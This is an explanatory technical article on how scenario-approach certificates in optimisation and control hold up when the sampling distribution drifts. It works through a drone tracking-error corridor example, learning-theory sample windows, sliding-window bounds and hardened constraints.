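# Scenario guarantees when the environment drifts

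## What a scenario certificate promises and where it needs a fixed distribution

The scenario approach is a method in optimisation and control engineering for choosing a design from randomly sampled data, with a formula that bounds how often the design will fail on unsampled data. Calafiore and Campi (2005) presented it in *Uncertain convex programs* as a way to handle a common problem, in which a design has to cope with an uncertain quantity that can take infinitely many values, such as the wind on an aircraft. Robust optimisation requires the design to work for every value, which is generally too hard to compute and can greatly worsen performance. In an extreme example from the paper, a constraint that applies to only a millionth of all cases raises the minimum objective value from zero to a million. Chance-constrained optimisation tolerates a small probability of failure, but the resulting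 problem is usually intractable too. The scenario approach replaces the infinite family of cases with N random ones and solves an ordinary optimisation problem.

The guarantee requires the next case to come from the same probability distribution as the N sampled ones. Over a long deployment, this condition often fails because seasons change the wind, propellers wear, and operators move machines to new sites.

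### The scenario program

Suppose a drone's flight controller is a neural network that has been trained and is now frozen. Its operators want to know how far gusts can push the drone off its planned path. They fly it through N random gust sequences and record the tracking error for each, which is the largest sideways departure from the path in centimetres, negative to the left and positive to the right. The operators then take the smallest interval [a, b] that contains all N errors and keep that corridor clear of obstacles. The interval is the design in this example, since the network is already fixed.

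Each gust sequence is a scenario, one sampled realisation of the uncertainty, and each imposes a constraint. The scenario program is the optimisation problem that picks the best design satisfying all of them:

minimise b − a, subject to a ≤ eᵢ ≤ b for i = 1, …, N,

where eᵢ is the error on flight i. The program has two decision variables, so d = 2. It is also convex: any mixture of two admissible designs is itself admissible, and the cost has no local minima to get stuck in.

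The violation probability V of a design is the probability that a new draw of the uncertainty violates its constraint. For the drone, V is the chance that the next gust sequence pushes it out of the corridor. Nobody can observe V directly because the distribution of gusts is unknown.

V is tractable because very few scenarios determine the solution. A support constraint is a sampled constraint whose removal changes the solution. The drone example has two, the leftmost error and the rightmost, and deleting any other flight from the log leaves the interval unchanged. Calafiore and Campi proved that a convex program with d variables has at most d support constraints, however many scenarios it contains.

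### Two layers of probability

V depends on the interval, and the interval depends on which gusts blew during the N flights, so V is random. A guarantee about V therefore needs two numbers. The risk level ε is the largest violation probability the certificate allows. The confidence parameter β is the probability, over the draw of the samples, that the certificate is false. A certificate is the statement that V is at most ε, made with confidence 1 − β.

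Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, describe the second layer as a "bad set" of possible samples. For example, an engineer could by bad luck draw the same scenario N times, and the solution would not generalise. β bounds the probability of drawing a sample from that set. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* treats each solution of a scenario program as the toss of a biased coin, where the solution is good with probability at least 1 − β.

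Suppose a million teams each ran their own flights and computed their own interval, with ε = 0.05 and β = 10^-6. On average, about one team would get an interval that more than 5% of future flights leave, and it could not tell this from its own data. For every other team, the next flight would leave the interval with probability 5% or less.

The required number of samples is much less sensitive to the confidence parameter β than to the risk level ε. For the drone, cutting β from 10^-6 to 10^-12 raises the number of flights from 326 to 607, while halving ε from 5% to 2.5% raises it from 326 to 660. Researchers therefore usually set β so low that engineers can ignore it, and argue about ε.

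### The binomial bound

In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, settled how many scenarios a convex program needs. For N independent scenarios from one distribution,

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. The right-hand side is a familiar quantity: the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. To obtain a certificate, an engineer picks ε and β and looks for the smallest N that brings this sum down to β.

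With d = 2 only two terms survive. At ε = 0.05 they are

0.95^N + N × 0.05 × 0.95^(N−1).

For N = 326, the first term is about 0.05 × 10^-6 and the second about 0.94 × 10^-6. Their sum is 0.99 × 10^-6, just under the target of 10^-6. For N = 325 the sum is 1.04 × 10^-6, which misses the target, so the operators need 326 flights.

A better proof could not lower that figure, because the bound holds with equality for every problem that has exactly d support constraints with probability one. Campi and Garatti call such problems fully supported. The drone's interval is one of them whenever the errors have a continuous distribution, since there is then always one leftmost flight and one rightmost. Campi and Garatti use a similar example, in which they seek the narrowest strip around a sloping line that contains 1,650 random points in the plane. The problem has three variables, and the strip covers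 at least 99% of the probability with confidence of about 1 − 10^-5.

The earlier 2005 theorem was much weaker, requiring d/(εβ) − 1 scenarios, which for the drone is just under forty million flights. A simple formula in the tutorial by Campi and colleagues, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), gives 633 flights, but a quick numerical search on the exact sum saves almost half of them.

Non-convex designs, including neural controllers whose weights engineers tune on the scenarios, have no such ceiling on the number of support constraints. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) therefore computes the risk level after solving, from the number of scenarios that suffice to reproduce the solution. With N = 1,000 and β = 10^-6, the risk level is 5.4% if six scenarios suffice and 7.7% if eleven do. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal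 Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2025), which solves a non-convex program to tune nonlinear controllers to withstand the largest possible disturbance, also assumes independent scenarios from a single distribution.

### Where the proof needs one distribution

The role of that assumption is clearest in an older, looser argument that counts subsets, from *A new bound on the generalization rate of sampled convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2004).

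1. Choose any d of the N scenarios and solve the program with those alone.
2. For at least one choice of subset, the result equals the full solution. The reason is that a program with more than d constraints always contains one that is not a support constraint. Remove it and the solution stays the same. Repeat until d constraints remain.
3. Now fix a subset and suppose that its solution is bad, meaning V > ε. It can be the full solution only if it also satisfies the other N − d scenarios. **Each of those is satisfied with probability 1 − V, which is less than 1 − ε.** The scenarios are independent, so the probability that all of them are satisfied is below (1 − ε)^(N−d).
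4. There are C(N, d) subsets. Adding up their probabilities gives P(V > ε) < C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d).

For the drone with 326 flights there are 52,975 pairs, each with a probability of at most 6.06 × 10^-8, and these sum to at most 0.0032. The subset argument therefore gives 99.7% confidence, while the exact bound gives 99.9999%. To reach β = 10^-6, the subset argument needs 501 flights. It is loose because step 3 treats every bad solution as if it were only barely bad. Campi and Garatti removed this slack by finding the whole distribution of V for a solution built on just d scenarios. In a fully supported problem, this V is at most α with probability α^d.

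The sentence in bold is where the argument needs identical distributions. V measures the risk from the *next* disturbance. The 1 − V in step 3 is the probability that an *already sampled* scenario is satisfied. The two belong together only if past and future share one distribution. Suppose instead that scenario i came from a distribution Pᵢ of its own. It is then satisfied with probability 1 − Vᵢ, where Vᵢ is the violation probability under Pᵢ, and a large V implies nothing about Vᵢ. If the operators flew all 326 flights in still summer air, an interval a few centimetres wide might satisfy every one of them with near certainty and fail on most days in autumn. Each factor in step 3 is then close to 1, so is their product, and no bound remains. (With a known limit on the drift one can bound the factors one by one, which is how the sliding-window methods proceed.)

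Independence is a separate assumption from a fixed distribution, and it allows the probabilities to be multiplied. When the environment drifts, scenarios can still be independent, but they come from different distributions.

Calafiore and Campi stated the assumption explicitly in 2005, when they wrote that the probability P plays a "double role". Engineers sample from P, and they also measure the risk by P. A short proof in the same paper shows why this matters. Suppose there are N + 1 flights, of which one, picked at random, is the future flight and the rest are the data. At most d of the N + 1 can be support constraints for the whole collection. If the future flight is not among them, removing it does not change the interval, so the interval computed from the data alone already contains it. The chance that the next flight breaks the corridor is therefore at most d/(N + 1) on average, or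 2/327 for the drone, about 0.6%. (The certificate's 5% is far larger because it is a level that V exceeds only once in a million samplings, whereas the 0.6% bounds an average.) The proof requires the future flight to be a random pick from the collection, which it is not if it takes place in a storm season and none of the other flights did.

These bounds are often called "distribution-free", which can mislead. They hold for any distribution P, without assuming that it is Gaussian or bounded, but P must stay the same. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) adds scenarios to a predictive controller that works directly from recorded data. In tests on a linear model of a Boeing 747 and a nonlinear two-tank system, the modified controller had far fewer constraint violations than the ordinary version. The method draws its scenarios at random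 from a buffer of the controller's own recent prediction errors. Independent draws from a fixed buffer are identically distributed, but their distribution is the buffer's, and future errors may not resemble it. An adaptive variant collects scenarios online so that the buffer can follow changing conditions. That seems sensible engineering, but it does not make the binomial bound valid for a distribution that has changed since the scenarios were collected.

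### Kinds of drift and how to measure them

Drift can be gradual, abrupt or periodic. Propeller wear is gradual, so errors barely change from week to week and the difference shows only over months. A heavier payload causes abrupt drift because the error distribution changes from one flight to the next, and all earlier data come from the old distribution. Daily thermals and yearly seasons cause periodic drift, so old data become relevant again when the cycle repeats.

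When drift is periodic, operators who sample at random times over the full cycle draw from a single distribution, the mixture over the cycle, and the binomial bound applies to it. But the certificate then covers a flight at a random time, so it can understate the risk of flying only at particular times. For example, a corridor with a violation probability of 5% over 24 hours might have 10% during the day and 0% at night, and an operator who flies only during the day faces the 10% probability.

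To say how far a distribution has moved, one needs a distance between distributions. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. It suits scenario certificates because a violation is an event. Let B be the set of disturbances that violate a given design, and write V_P and V_Q for its violation probability under each distribution. Then

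V_Q = Q(B) = P(B) + (Q(B) − P(B)) ≤ V_P + TV(P, Q).

Moving from P to Q thus raises the violation probability by at most their total variation distance. This bound holds even though the set B depends on the design, and therefore on the samples, because the distance covers all events at once. If the operators certified the corridor at 5% and the gust distribution has since moved by 0.03 in total variation, the violation probability is at most 8%, still with confidence 1 − β. The distances can add up over many small steps, so the guarantee can weaken over time.

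The inequality covers the worst case, in which all of the drift adds risk. It holds with equality if 3% of all flights, each of which would previously have stayed inside the corridor, now meet a new kind of gust that always pushes them out. If the weather turns calmer instead, the total variation distance may be just as large even though the true risk falls.

The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far outcomes move. If two distributions are heaps of sand, it is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one heap into the other. For the drone, it is measured in centimetres. A steady crosswind that shifts every error 1 cm to the right produces a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1 cm. The total variation distance for the same shift depends on how spread out the errors are. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 cm, it is about 0.013; if the standard deviation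 is 1 mm, it is practically 1, because the old and new errors hardly overlap. A change can also be small in total variation but large in Wasserstein distance. If one flight in a hundred meets a freak gust that throws the drone an extra 10 m to the right, the total variation distance is at most 0.01, but the Wasserstein distance is 10 cm.

A certificate can fail even when the Wasserstein distance is small. If most errors sit just inside the edge of the corridor, a shift of 1 cm can move them all outside. Operators can guard against this by widening the corridor by a margin r on each side. A flight then leaves the wider corridor only if it would have left the old one or if the drift moved its error by more than r. If the average movement is W, the share of flights that moved by more than r is at most W/r, so the violation probability of the wider corridor under Q is at most V_P + W/r. With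 W = 1 cm and a margin of 50 cm, drift adds at most 2 percentage points.

Both inequalities require a number for the drift, and it is not obvious how to get one from a log of past flights. Engineers have responded in four ways. They can assume a bound on how fast the distribution moves, and use it to decide which samples are recent enough to count and how much risk to add. They can re-solve the scenario program at every step with new scenarios, so that each solution only has to hold for one step. They can keep using a certificate while monitoring data agree with it, and renew it when they do not. Or they can guarantee only the long-run violation frequency, which is the share of time steps over the whole deployment at which the constraint fails, and make no claim about the next disturbance.

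## Assuming a bound on drift: how learning theory sets the sample window

Past flights carry no information about the next one unless something connects them. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, described an extreme case in which an adversary tosses a coin before each trial to decide whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". No prediction method can expect to be right more than half the time, however much data it has. Helmbold and Long therefore assumed that the world changes slowly, and asked how much change per trial a method can tolerate.

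Any guarantee about the next disturbance requires some assumption about how much the environment can drift. The binomial bound assumes no drift. Even an operator who monitors the drone closely assumes that nothing large changes between the last reading and the next flight.

A bound on the drift is about the weakest assumption that still gives a guarantee. The drift rate Δ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the distributions of two consecutive samples. This assumption does not restrict the direction of change or require a model of the season or the wear. An adversary may even choose the whole sequence of distributions in advance, as long as each step is at most Δ.

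### Statistical error and drift error

Given Δ, operators can work out how many past flights to use. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, split the error of an estimate from the latest r samples into two parts. For the drone, take any corridor and compare the share of the last r flights that left it with the probability that the next flight will. Between these two numbers lies a third, the average of the probabilities that held during the r flights. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most

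(observed share versus average probability) + (average probability versus next probability).

The first part is the statistical error, which comes from having only r flights. For a corridor fixed in advance, it is typically below 1/√r. But the operators pick the corridor after seeing the flights, so the observed share has to be accurate for every possible corridor at once. How much this increases the error depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension ν, the largest number of points that a family of sets can separate in every possible way. Intervals have ν = 2, because an interval can contain both of two tracking errors, neither, or either one alone, but with three it can't contain the outer two without the middle one. The worst statistical error over the family is of order √(ν/r).

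This part does not need a fixed distribution. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012) point out in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* that the inequality behind it requires the samples to be independent, but they need not be identically distributed.

The second part is the drift error. The latest flight's distribution is within Δ of the next flight's, the one before it within 2Δ, and the oldest within rΔ. These bounds average (r + 1)Δ/2, so the drift error is at most rΔ.

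A longer window shrinks the first part and enlarges the second. With all constants set to 1, the sum is

√(ν/r) + rΔ.

Setting the sum's derivative to zero gives r = (ν/(4Δ²))^(1/3), at which the sum is 3(νΔ/4)^(1/3). The best window is therefore of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and the error is of order (νΔ)^(1/3). For corridors with ν = 2 and a drift rate of Δ = 10^-4, the window is 368 flights and the error is about 0.11.

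| Window r | Statistical error | Drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.010 | 0.151 |
| 368 | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.100 | 0.145 |
| 5,000 | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.520 |

Using a window half or twice the best length raises the error by less than 2 percentage points. Operators with 50,000 recorded flights should still use only the last few hundred, so the bigger log leaves their error at 11 points. To halve it, they would need an environment that drifts eight times more slowly.

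The guarantee weakens once the actual constants are included. Mohri and Muñoz Medina proved a version with explicit constants that measures error against the best design available for the next step. Its leading term is 3((C + C′)/2)^(2/3)(νΔ)^(1/3), where C depends on the family of designs and C′ on the confidence. If C + C′ = 1, the formula again gives a window of 368 flights and an error of 0.11. But at the confidence level used for the drone, β = 10^-6, C′ alone is about 3.8. Even with C set to zero, the best window is about 900 flights and the guaranteed error is 0.27. The cube-root rule is useful for understanding how the window scales with the drift, but the bound is too loose for a certificate.

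The calculation also takes Δ as known. Mazzetto and Upfal call that requirement often unrealistic, and their own algorithm chooses the window without it.

### Square root or cube root

The cube root applies to the hardest version of the problem, in which even the best design sometimes fails. The error is much smaller if some design never fails.

Suppose a design has a flaw that shows up with probability ε. If a flawless design exists, a single failure is enough to rule out the flawed one, and this takes about 1/ε samples. If the best design also fails now and then, one has to tell a failure rate p from a failure rate p + ε. Random fluctuations in r samples are about 1/√r, so this takes about 1/ε² samples. Meanwhile the environment moves by Δ per sample. For the evidence to remain useful, the total movement should stay below ε:

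- with a flawless design, Δ × 1/ε ≤ ε, so Δ can be at most about ε²;
- without one, Δ × 1/ε² ≤ ε, so Δ can be at most about ε³.

A more flexible family requires more samples in proportion to ν, so the drift limits become ε²/ν and ε³/ν. Solving for ε gives an error of order √(νΔ) in the first case and (νΔ)^(1/3) in the second. For an error of 5% and ν = 2, again with unit constants, the tolerable drift per flight is one part in 800 in the first case and one part in 16,000 in the second.

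Researchers took most of the 1990s to prove these rates. They worked on classification, in which a learner predicts a yes-or-no label for each new example. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples*, Helmbold and Long (1991) let the rule that assigns the labels, called the target, change slightly between examples. They showed that for two common families of targets, half-spaces and boxes, no algorithm can tolerate a drift above a constant times ε²/ν, even with unlimited computing power. One of their methods tolerated drift within a logarithmic factor of this limit, but it was too slow to use. A more practical method tolerated only about ε³/ν.

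In 1994 Helmbold and Long closed most of that gap with a simple algorithm that ignores all but the most recent examples and picks the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on them. The improvement came from their analysis, which requires only that no bad hypothesis looks nearly perfect. Applying Vapnik and Chervonenkis's results directly would require an accurate error estimate for every hypothesis, which takes about 1/ε times as many samples.

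*Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) lets the distribution of the examples drift instead of the target. Its upper bound on the error first falls in proportion to ν/t, where t is the number of examples, and then settles at a level that grows with the square root of the drift. The paper also considers the harder case in which examples and labels drift together and the labels need not follow any rule in the family.

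For that case, Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, showed that an algorithm can come within ε of the best hypothesis if the drift is at most of order ε³/(ν log(1/ε)), and that no algorithm can tolerate drift of more than order ε³/ν. Long (1999), in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*, removed the logarithms. The cube-root rate (νΔ)^(1/3) is thus the best possible in general, up to a constant.

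The ε² results assume noise-free labels, but not all of them assume that one hypothesis fits all the data. In Helmbold and Long's setting the target moves, so there may be no single hypothesis that fits more than a few recent examples. At each moment one hypothesis in the family is exactly right, and it conflicts with older examples only where the target has moved since. Barve and Long have a separate result for the case in which one hypothesis fits everything, because the target is fixed, the labels are noise-free and only the distribution drifts. In that case, any algorithm that fits all the examples tolerates a drift of order ε²/(ν log(1/ε)).

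A scenario program resembles this last case because its solution satisfies every sampled constraint. With a fixed distribution, its risk falls roughly like d/N rather than √(d/N), so under drift one can expect a square-root rate, with the number of support constraints in place of ν. Minimising ν/r + rΔ for ν = 2 and Δ = 10^-4 gives a window of 141 flights and an error of 2.8%, instead of 368 flights and 11%.

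### Weakening the assumption

A constant Δ rules out sudden changes, such as a heavier payload, but the theory also allows the drift rate to vary. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) describes a bound, based on Helmbold and Long's work, that gives each step its own drift rate Δ_t. For each window length r, the bound adds the average accumulated drift inside the window to a statistical term of order ν log(r/ν)/r, and the best window is the one with the smallest sum. Some steps may even have Δ_t = 1, a complete break. The best window then usually starts just after the break, so the guarantee is weak at first and improves as new samples arrive. To choose the window this way, operators have to know when the break happened.

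A second way to weaken the assumption is to measure drift with a different distance. Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event, including events irrelevant to the design. Suppose a drone's logger used to round tracking errors to even millimetres and now rounds them to odd ones. No reading can occur under both systems, so the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. But if the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 cm, the probability that an error falls within any given corridor changes by less than 1%.

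Mohri and Muñoz Medina replaced total variation with the discrepancy, a measure that researchers first used for moving a trained model from one domain to another. For two distributions P and Q it is the largest change in expected loss over all hypotheses in the family. In terms of violations,

disc(P, Q) = max over designs h of |V_P(h) − V_Q(h)|.

The discrepancy is never larger than the total variation distance, and bounding it is enough for the argument because the drift error involves only designs that the operators could choose. All the window calculations therefore hold with Δ as a bound on the discrepancy between consecutive distributions. For the logger, this lowers Δ from 1 to below 0.01.

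Discrepancy is also easier to measure. Mohri and Muñoz Medina argue that nobody can estimate the older distance accurately and efficiently from finite samples, whereas one form of the discrepancy can be estimated even from unlabelled data. Mazzetto and Upfal note that this estimation strategy needs several samples from each distribution, so it helps a fleet operator with a hundred flights a day but helps little when every sample comes from a different distribution.

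### Learning a moving target

Propeller wear is a different kind of drift from a change in the weather, because the same gust pushes a worn drone further off its path even if the distribution of gusts stays the same. Learning theory treats this as a moving target. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) covers the case in which the distribution and the target drift together, and gives an algorithm whose error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

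Helmbold and Long bounded the probability of a mistake averaged over all possible samples. *Finite sample learning of moving targets* (Vertovec, Margellos and Prandini, 2024) instead bounds the probability of a mistake with a given confidence over the draw of the samples, as a scenario certificate does.

In their setting, N independent examples come from one fixed distribution, but a different target labels each of them. Let μ be the average probability, over the N past targets, that a past target and the next one disagree about a random example. The theorem assumes that μ lies between a known minimum μ_min and a known maximum μ̄, with μ̄ below 1/4. If the learner picks a hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the recorded labels, then with confidence 1 − β its error against the next target is at most

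4μ̄ + ε.

More samples can shrink ε but not 4μ̄. The factor of 4 arises as follows.

1. The next target disagrees with a share μ of the recorded labels on average. With high probability the actual share is at most 2μ̄.
2. The next target is itself one of the candidates. The chosen hypothesis makes the fewest mistakes, so it too disagrees with at most 2μ̄ of the labels.
3. Wherever the chosen hypothesis and the next target differ, one of them must disagree with the recorded label. They therefore differ on at most 4μ̄ of the examples.
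4. A VC bound carries this from the recorded examples to a new one and adds ε.

The number of samples must be at least the larger of two terms:

ln(2/β) / (2μ_min²) and (5(4μ̄ + ε)/ε²) × (ln(8/β) + ν ln(40(4μ̄ + ε)/ε²)).

The first makes step 1 work and the second step 4.

Vertovec and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of automatic emergency braking, where a car measures its speed and the distance to an obstacle and must predict whether it can stop in time. The answer changes as the brakes wear and the load varies. The car starts at 900 kg, obstacles are 40 to 120 m away, speeds centre on 70 km/h, and the braking force shrinks by an average of 3 parts in 10 million at each step, or about 3.5% over the whole record. The car obtains one labelled example each time it brakes.

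With β = 10^-6, ε = 1%, μ̄ = 2% and μ_min = 0.78%, the theorem requires 119,237 examples. The researchers found the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. After they discarded the 95% of examples that could not affect the answer, the solver took 561 seconds. The resulting rule disagreed with 1,335 of the recorded labels. In 500 further runs with 5,000 fresh examples each, its average error was about 2.4%, below the guaranteed maximum of 9%.

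The guarantee held in these runs, but it is loose by a factor of almost four. It also counts both kinds of mistake together, although wrongly predicting that the car can stop is far more dangerous than braking for no reason. The researchers assume that engineers know the limits on μ from the expected wear of the brakes. This is plausible, and brakes are one of the better cases for assuming a bound on drift.

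The trade-off between old and new data also remains, because μ̄ covers the whole window. If the target moves steadily in one direction by Δ per example, μ can be as large as (N + 1)Δ/2. To keep this below 2% over 119,237 examples, Δ must be at most 3.4 × 10^-7, which means that with each braking the label can change for only about one case in three million. A faster steady drift would require a larger μ̄, which would weaken the guarantee.

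### Does the target have to keep moving?

Assuming a minimum change μ_min is odd, because a slower target should be easier to learn, yet the first term grows without limit as μ_min falls toward zero. In the braking example, this term determines the figure of 119,237 examples. Halving μ_min to 0.39% would raise the requirement to about 477,000, and lowering it to 0.1% would raise it to 7.3 million. Vertovec and colleagues need a separate proof for a target that never moves, which brings the requirement back down.

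They correctly explain that, with few samples, the observed change may be much faster than the true average. The later steps still hold as long as the observed change stays below 2μ̄, because that bound is all they use.

The assumption in fact seems unnecessary. Step 1 relies on Hoeffding's inequality, by which the number of disagreements among N independent examples exceeds its expected value Nμ by more than τ with probability at most exp(−2τ²/N). The inequality holds for any positive τ. Vertovec and colleagues choose τ = Nμ, which gives exp(−2Nμ²), and this is close to 1 when μ is tiny. Choose τ = Nμ̄ instead:

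P(disagreements > Nμ + Nμ̄) ≤ exp(−2Nμ̄²).

Since μ ≤ μ̄, any count above 2Nμ̄ is also above Nμ + Nμ̄, so it is at least as unlikely. This is what step 1 requires, and μ_min appears nowhere else in the proof. The first term becomes ln(2/β)/(2μ̄²), which is 18,136 examples for the car. The second term, about 118,700, then sets the requirement. The total hardly changes in this experiment, but it no longer grows when the target slows down. (The new first term does grow if μ̄ itself is very small. But μ̄ is only an upper limit, so engineers can enter a larger value at the price of a weaker guarantee.)

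Vertovec and colleagues thought that a step in Helmbold and Long's proof replaced μ with μ̄ in the wrong direction, and they added the minimum to repair it. However, the technical-report version of the proof, *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1991), compares the number of disagreements with a fixed threshold, twice the largest expected number that the theorem allows. A slower target only makes the count less likely to exceed this threshold. Helmbold and Long use a Chernoff bound, which is sharper than Hoeffding's inequality for rare events and reduces the first term for the car to (3/μ̄) ln(2/β), or 2,177 examples.

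## Sliding-window scenario programs with a known drift bound

For the drone, the explicit learning-theory bound guarantees an error of 27 percentage points at best. A scenario program can give a much tighter guarantee under the same kind of assumption. A sliding-window scenario program is the ordinary program restricted to the latest N samples, so each new flight replaces the oldest one.

### The subset argument with ages

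Count the flights backwards, so that the latest has age 1, the one before it age 2, and so on. If the drift rate is Δ, the distribution of a flight of age a lies within aΔ of the next flight's in total variation. The subset argument for a fixed distribution then needs only one change. (The bound below is a direct adaptation of that argument, not a theorem quoted from the literature.)

Drift does not affect the choice of subsets, which is pure geometry. It matters only for the flights outside the chosen subset. Suppose that the subset's solution is bad, meaning that the next flight violates it with probability V > ε. A flight of age a then violates it with probability above ε − aΔ, so it satisfies it with probability at most 1 − max(0, ε − aΔ). Multiplying over the N − d remaining flights and adding up the subsets, as before, gives

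P(V > ε) ≤ Σ over subsets I of d ages, Π over ages a not in I, of (1 − max(0, ε − aΔ)).

With Δ = 0, this is the old bound C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d). The argument also requires that the environment not react to the data. If the operators stopped flying a route because the drone had strayed there, later distributions would depend on earlier errors and the multiplication would be invalid.

For 700 flights and d = 2 the sum has 244,650 terms, but a short recursion computes it. If S_j is the same sum over subsets of j ages, adding one more flight with factor q turns S_j into qS_j + S_(j−1), because each subset either excludes the new flight, which then contributes q, or includes it and j − 1 others.

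### How long the window should be

With ε = 0.07 and Δ = 10^-4, the latest flight contributes a factor of 0.930, a flight of age 350 contributes 0.965, and a flight of age 700 contributes 1. A flight of age ε/Δ = 700 or more provides no evidence, because even a bad corridor might have contained it with probability 1. Such flights still add subsets to the sum, so they make the bound slightly worse.

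Flights slightly younger than ε/Δ don't lower the bound either. By the recursion, adding a flight of age a lowers the bound only if ε − aΔ is greater than S_(d−1)/S_d, which is roughly d/N. The best window is therefore about d/ε flights shorter than ε/Δ. For the drone, with d = 2, Δ = 10^-4 and β = 10^-6, the smallest ε that works is 0.0717. Here ε/Δ is 717 and the best window is 689 flights.

| Window N | Risk level without drift | Risk level with Δ = 10^-4 |
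|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| 500 | 3.3% | 7.5% |
| 689 | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 7.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.33% | 7.7% |

Drift explains only part of the gap between the two columns. The middle column uses the exact binomial bound, and the right-hand column uses the looser subset argument. Without drift, the subset argument would give 3.7% for 689 flights, so drift roughly doubles the risk level and the looser argument accounts for the rest of the gap. Campi and Garatti's proof of the exact bound requires interchangeable samples, so it does not carry over directly to the drifting case.

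Adding flights can only widen an interval, so operators who leave old flights in the program keep the 7.2% certificate from the latest 689. The only downside is that the interval may be wider. The same guarantee does not hold for a design that can shift sideways when new constraints arrive.

The size of ε follows from a triangle. When the factors are close to 1, their product is about exp(−Σ(ε − aΔ)). The terms in this sum fall steadily from ε to zero over ε/Δ flights, so they add up to about ε²/(2Δ). Setting C(N, d) exp(−ε²/(2Δ)) equal to β gives

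ε ≈ √(2Δ (ln C(N, d) + ln(1/β))).

For the drone this is 7.2%. Apart from slowly varying logarithms, ε grows like √Δ, the square-root rate from learning theory. The full sum gives 21% with 202 flights at Δ = 10^-3, 2.4% with about 2,300 at 10^-5, and 0.79% with about 7,600 at 10^-6. A design with ten variables instead of two would raise the drone's 7.2% to about 12%.

The drift Δ is measured per flight, not per day. If the weather changes at a rate that doesn't depend on how often operators fly, those who fly ten times as often see a tenth of the drift between consecutive flights, and the risk level they can certify falls by a factor of about three.

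Everything so far assumes that Δ is known, but an error in Δ affects β far more than ε. Suppose that the true drift rate is 2 × 10^-4. The bound on the probability that the 7.2% certificate is false then rises from one in a million to 0.49. But the same 689 flights still support a risk level of 10.1% at the original confidence, because β depends exponentially on ε and a small increase in ε greatly reduces β. Operators who are unsure of Δ should therefore use a pessimistic value and accept the larger ε.

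### Hardened constraints

Where total variation is too coarse, operators can use the Wasserstein distance with a safety margin. One way to provide the margin is to harden the program's constraints, so that each constraint has to hold at every value within a radius r of the sampled one. In the drone's program, the corridor then has to contain the whole segment from e − r to e + r for each recorded error e.

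Yan, Parise and Bitar (2022), in *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments*, proved the inequality that makes this work. Let ρ be an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of an old sample and that of the next one. Then, for any fixed design,

P(the old sample satisfies the hardened constraint) ≤ P(the next sample satisfies the plain constraint) + ρ/r.

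The proof is a coupling argument, similar to the earlier widening of the corridor by a margin. It pairs each error drawn from the old distribution with one drawn from the new distribution, so that the average gap within a pair is at most ρ. If the old error satisfies the hardened constraint, the new one can violate the plain constraint only if the gap exceeds r, which happens with probability at most ρ/r.

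So if the next flight violates a design with probability above ε, an old flight violates the hardened version with probability above ε − ρ/r. The subset argument still holds, with the penalty ρ/r replacing aΔ.

Suppose the drone's errors move by at most 0.05 mm per flight and the operators choose a margin of r = 50 cm. Then ρ/r is 10^-4 times the age, so the earlier figures of 689 flights and a 7.2% risk level still apply. The margin makes the corridor a metre wider in total. Since ε grows like the square root of the ratio of movement per flight to r, halving the risk level would take roughly four times the margin.

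Hardening is worthwhile when the errors are tightly bunched or rounded, or when engineers can bound how far the errors move but know nothing about the shape of their distribution. If the errors are instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 cm, a sideways shift of 0.05 mm changes the distribution by only about 6.6 × 10^-5 in total variation, so the plain program certifies about 6% with no margin.

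### Larger margins for older samples

Yan and colleagues developed their inequality for sample average approximation, which is related to the scenario approach and allows a design to violate a chosen share α of the sampled constraints. They expect drift from causes such as ageing sensors, sudden hardware faults and changes in user behaviour. They assume a known "variation budget", a function that limits how far the distribution can move over any given number of steps. It can describe slow drift, rare large jumps or both.

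For a finite set of candidate designs, they bound the probability that any bad design passes the test. A bad design violates each hardened constraint with at least the probability

pᵢ = max(0, ε − ρᵢ/rᵢ),

where ρᵢ and rᵢ are the drift bound and the radius for sample i. The number of violations is therefore at least as large, in distribution, as the number of heads from N coins with these different biases. The bound is the probability of at most αN heads, multiplied by the number of designs. For infinitely many designs, the proof needs a limit on how fast the constraint changes with the design, and a further tightening of the constraints.

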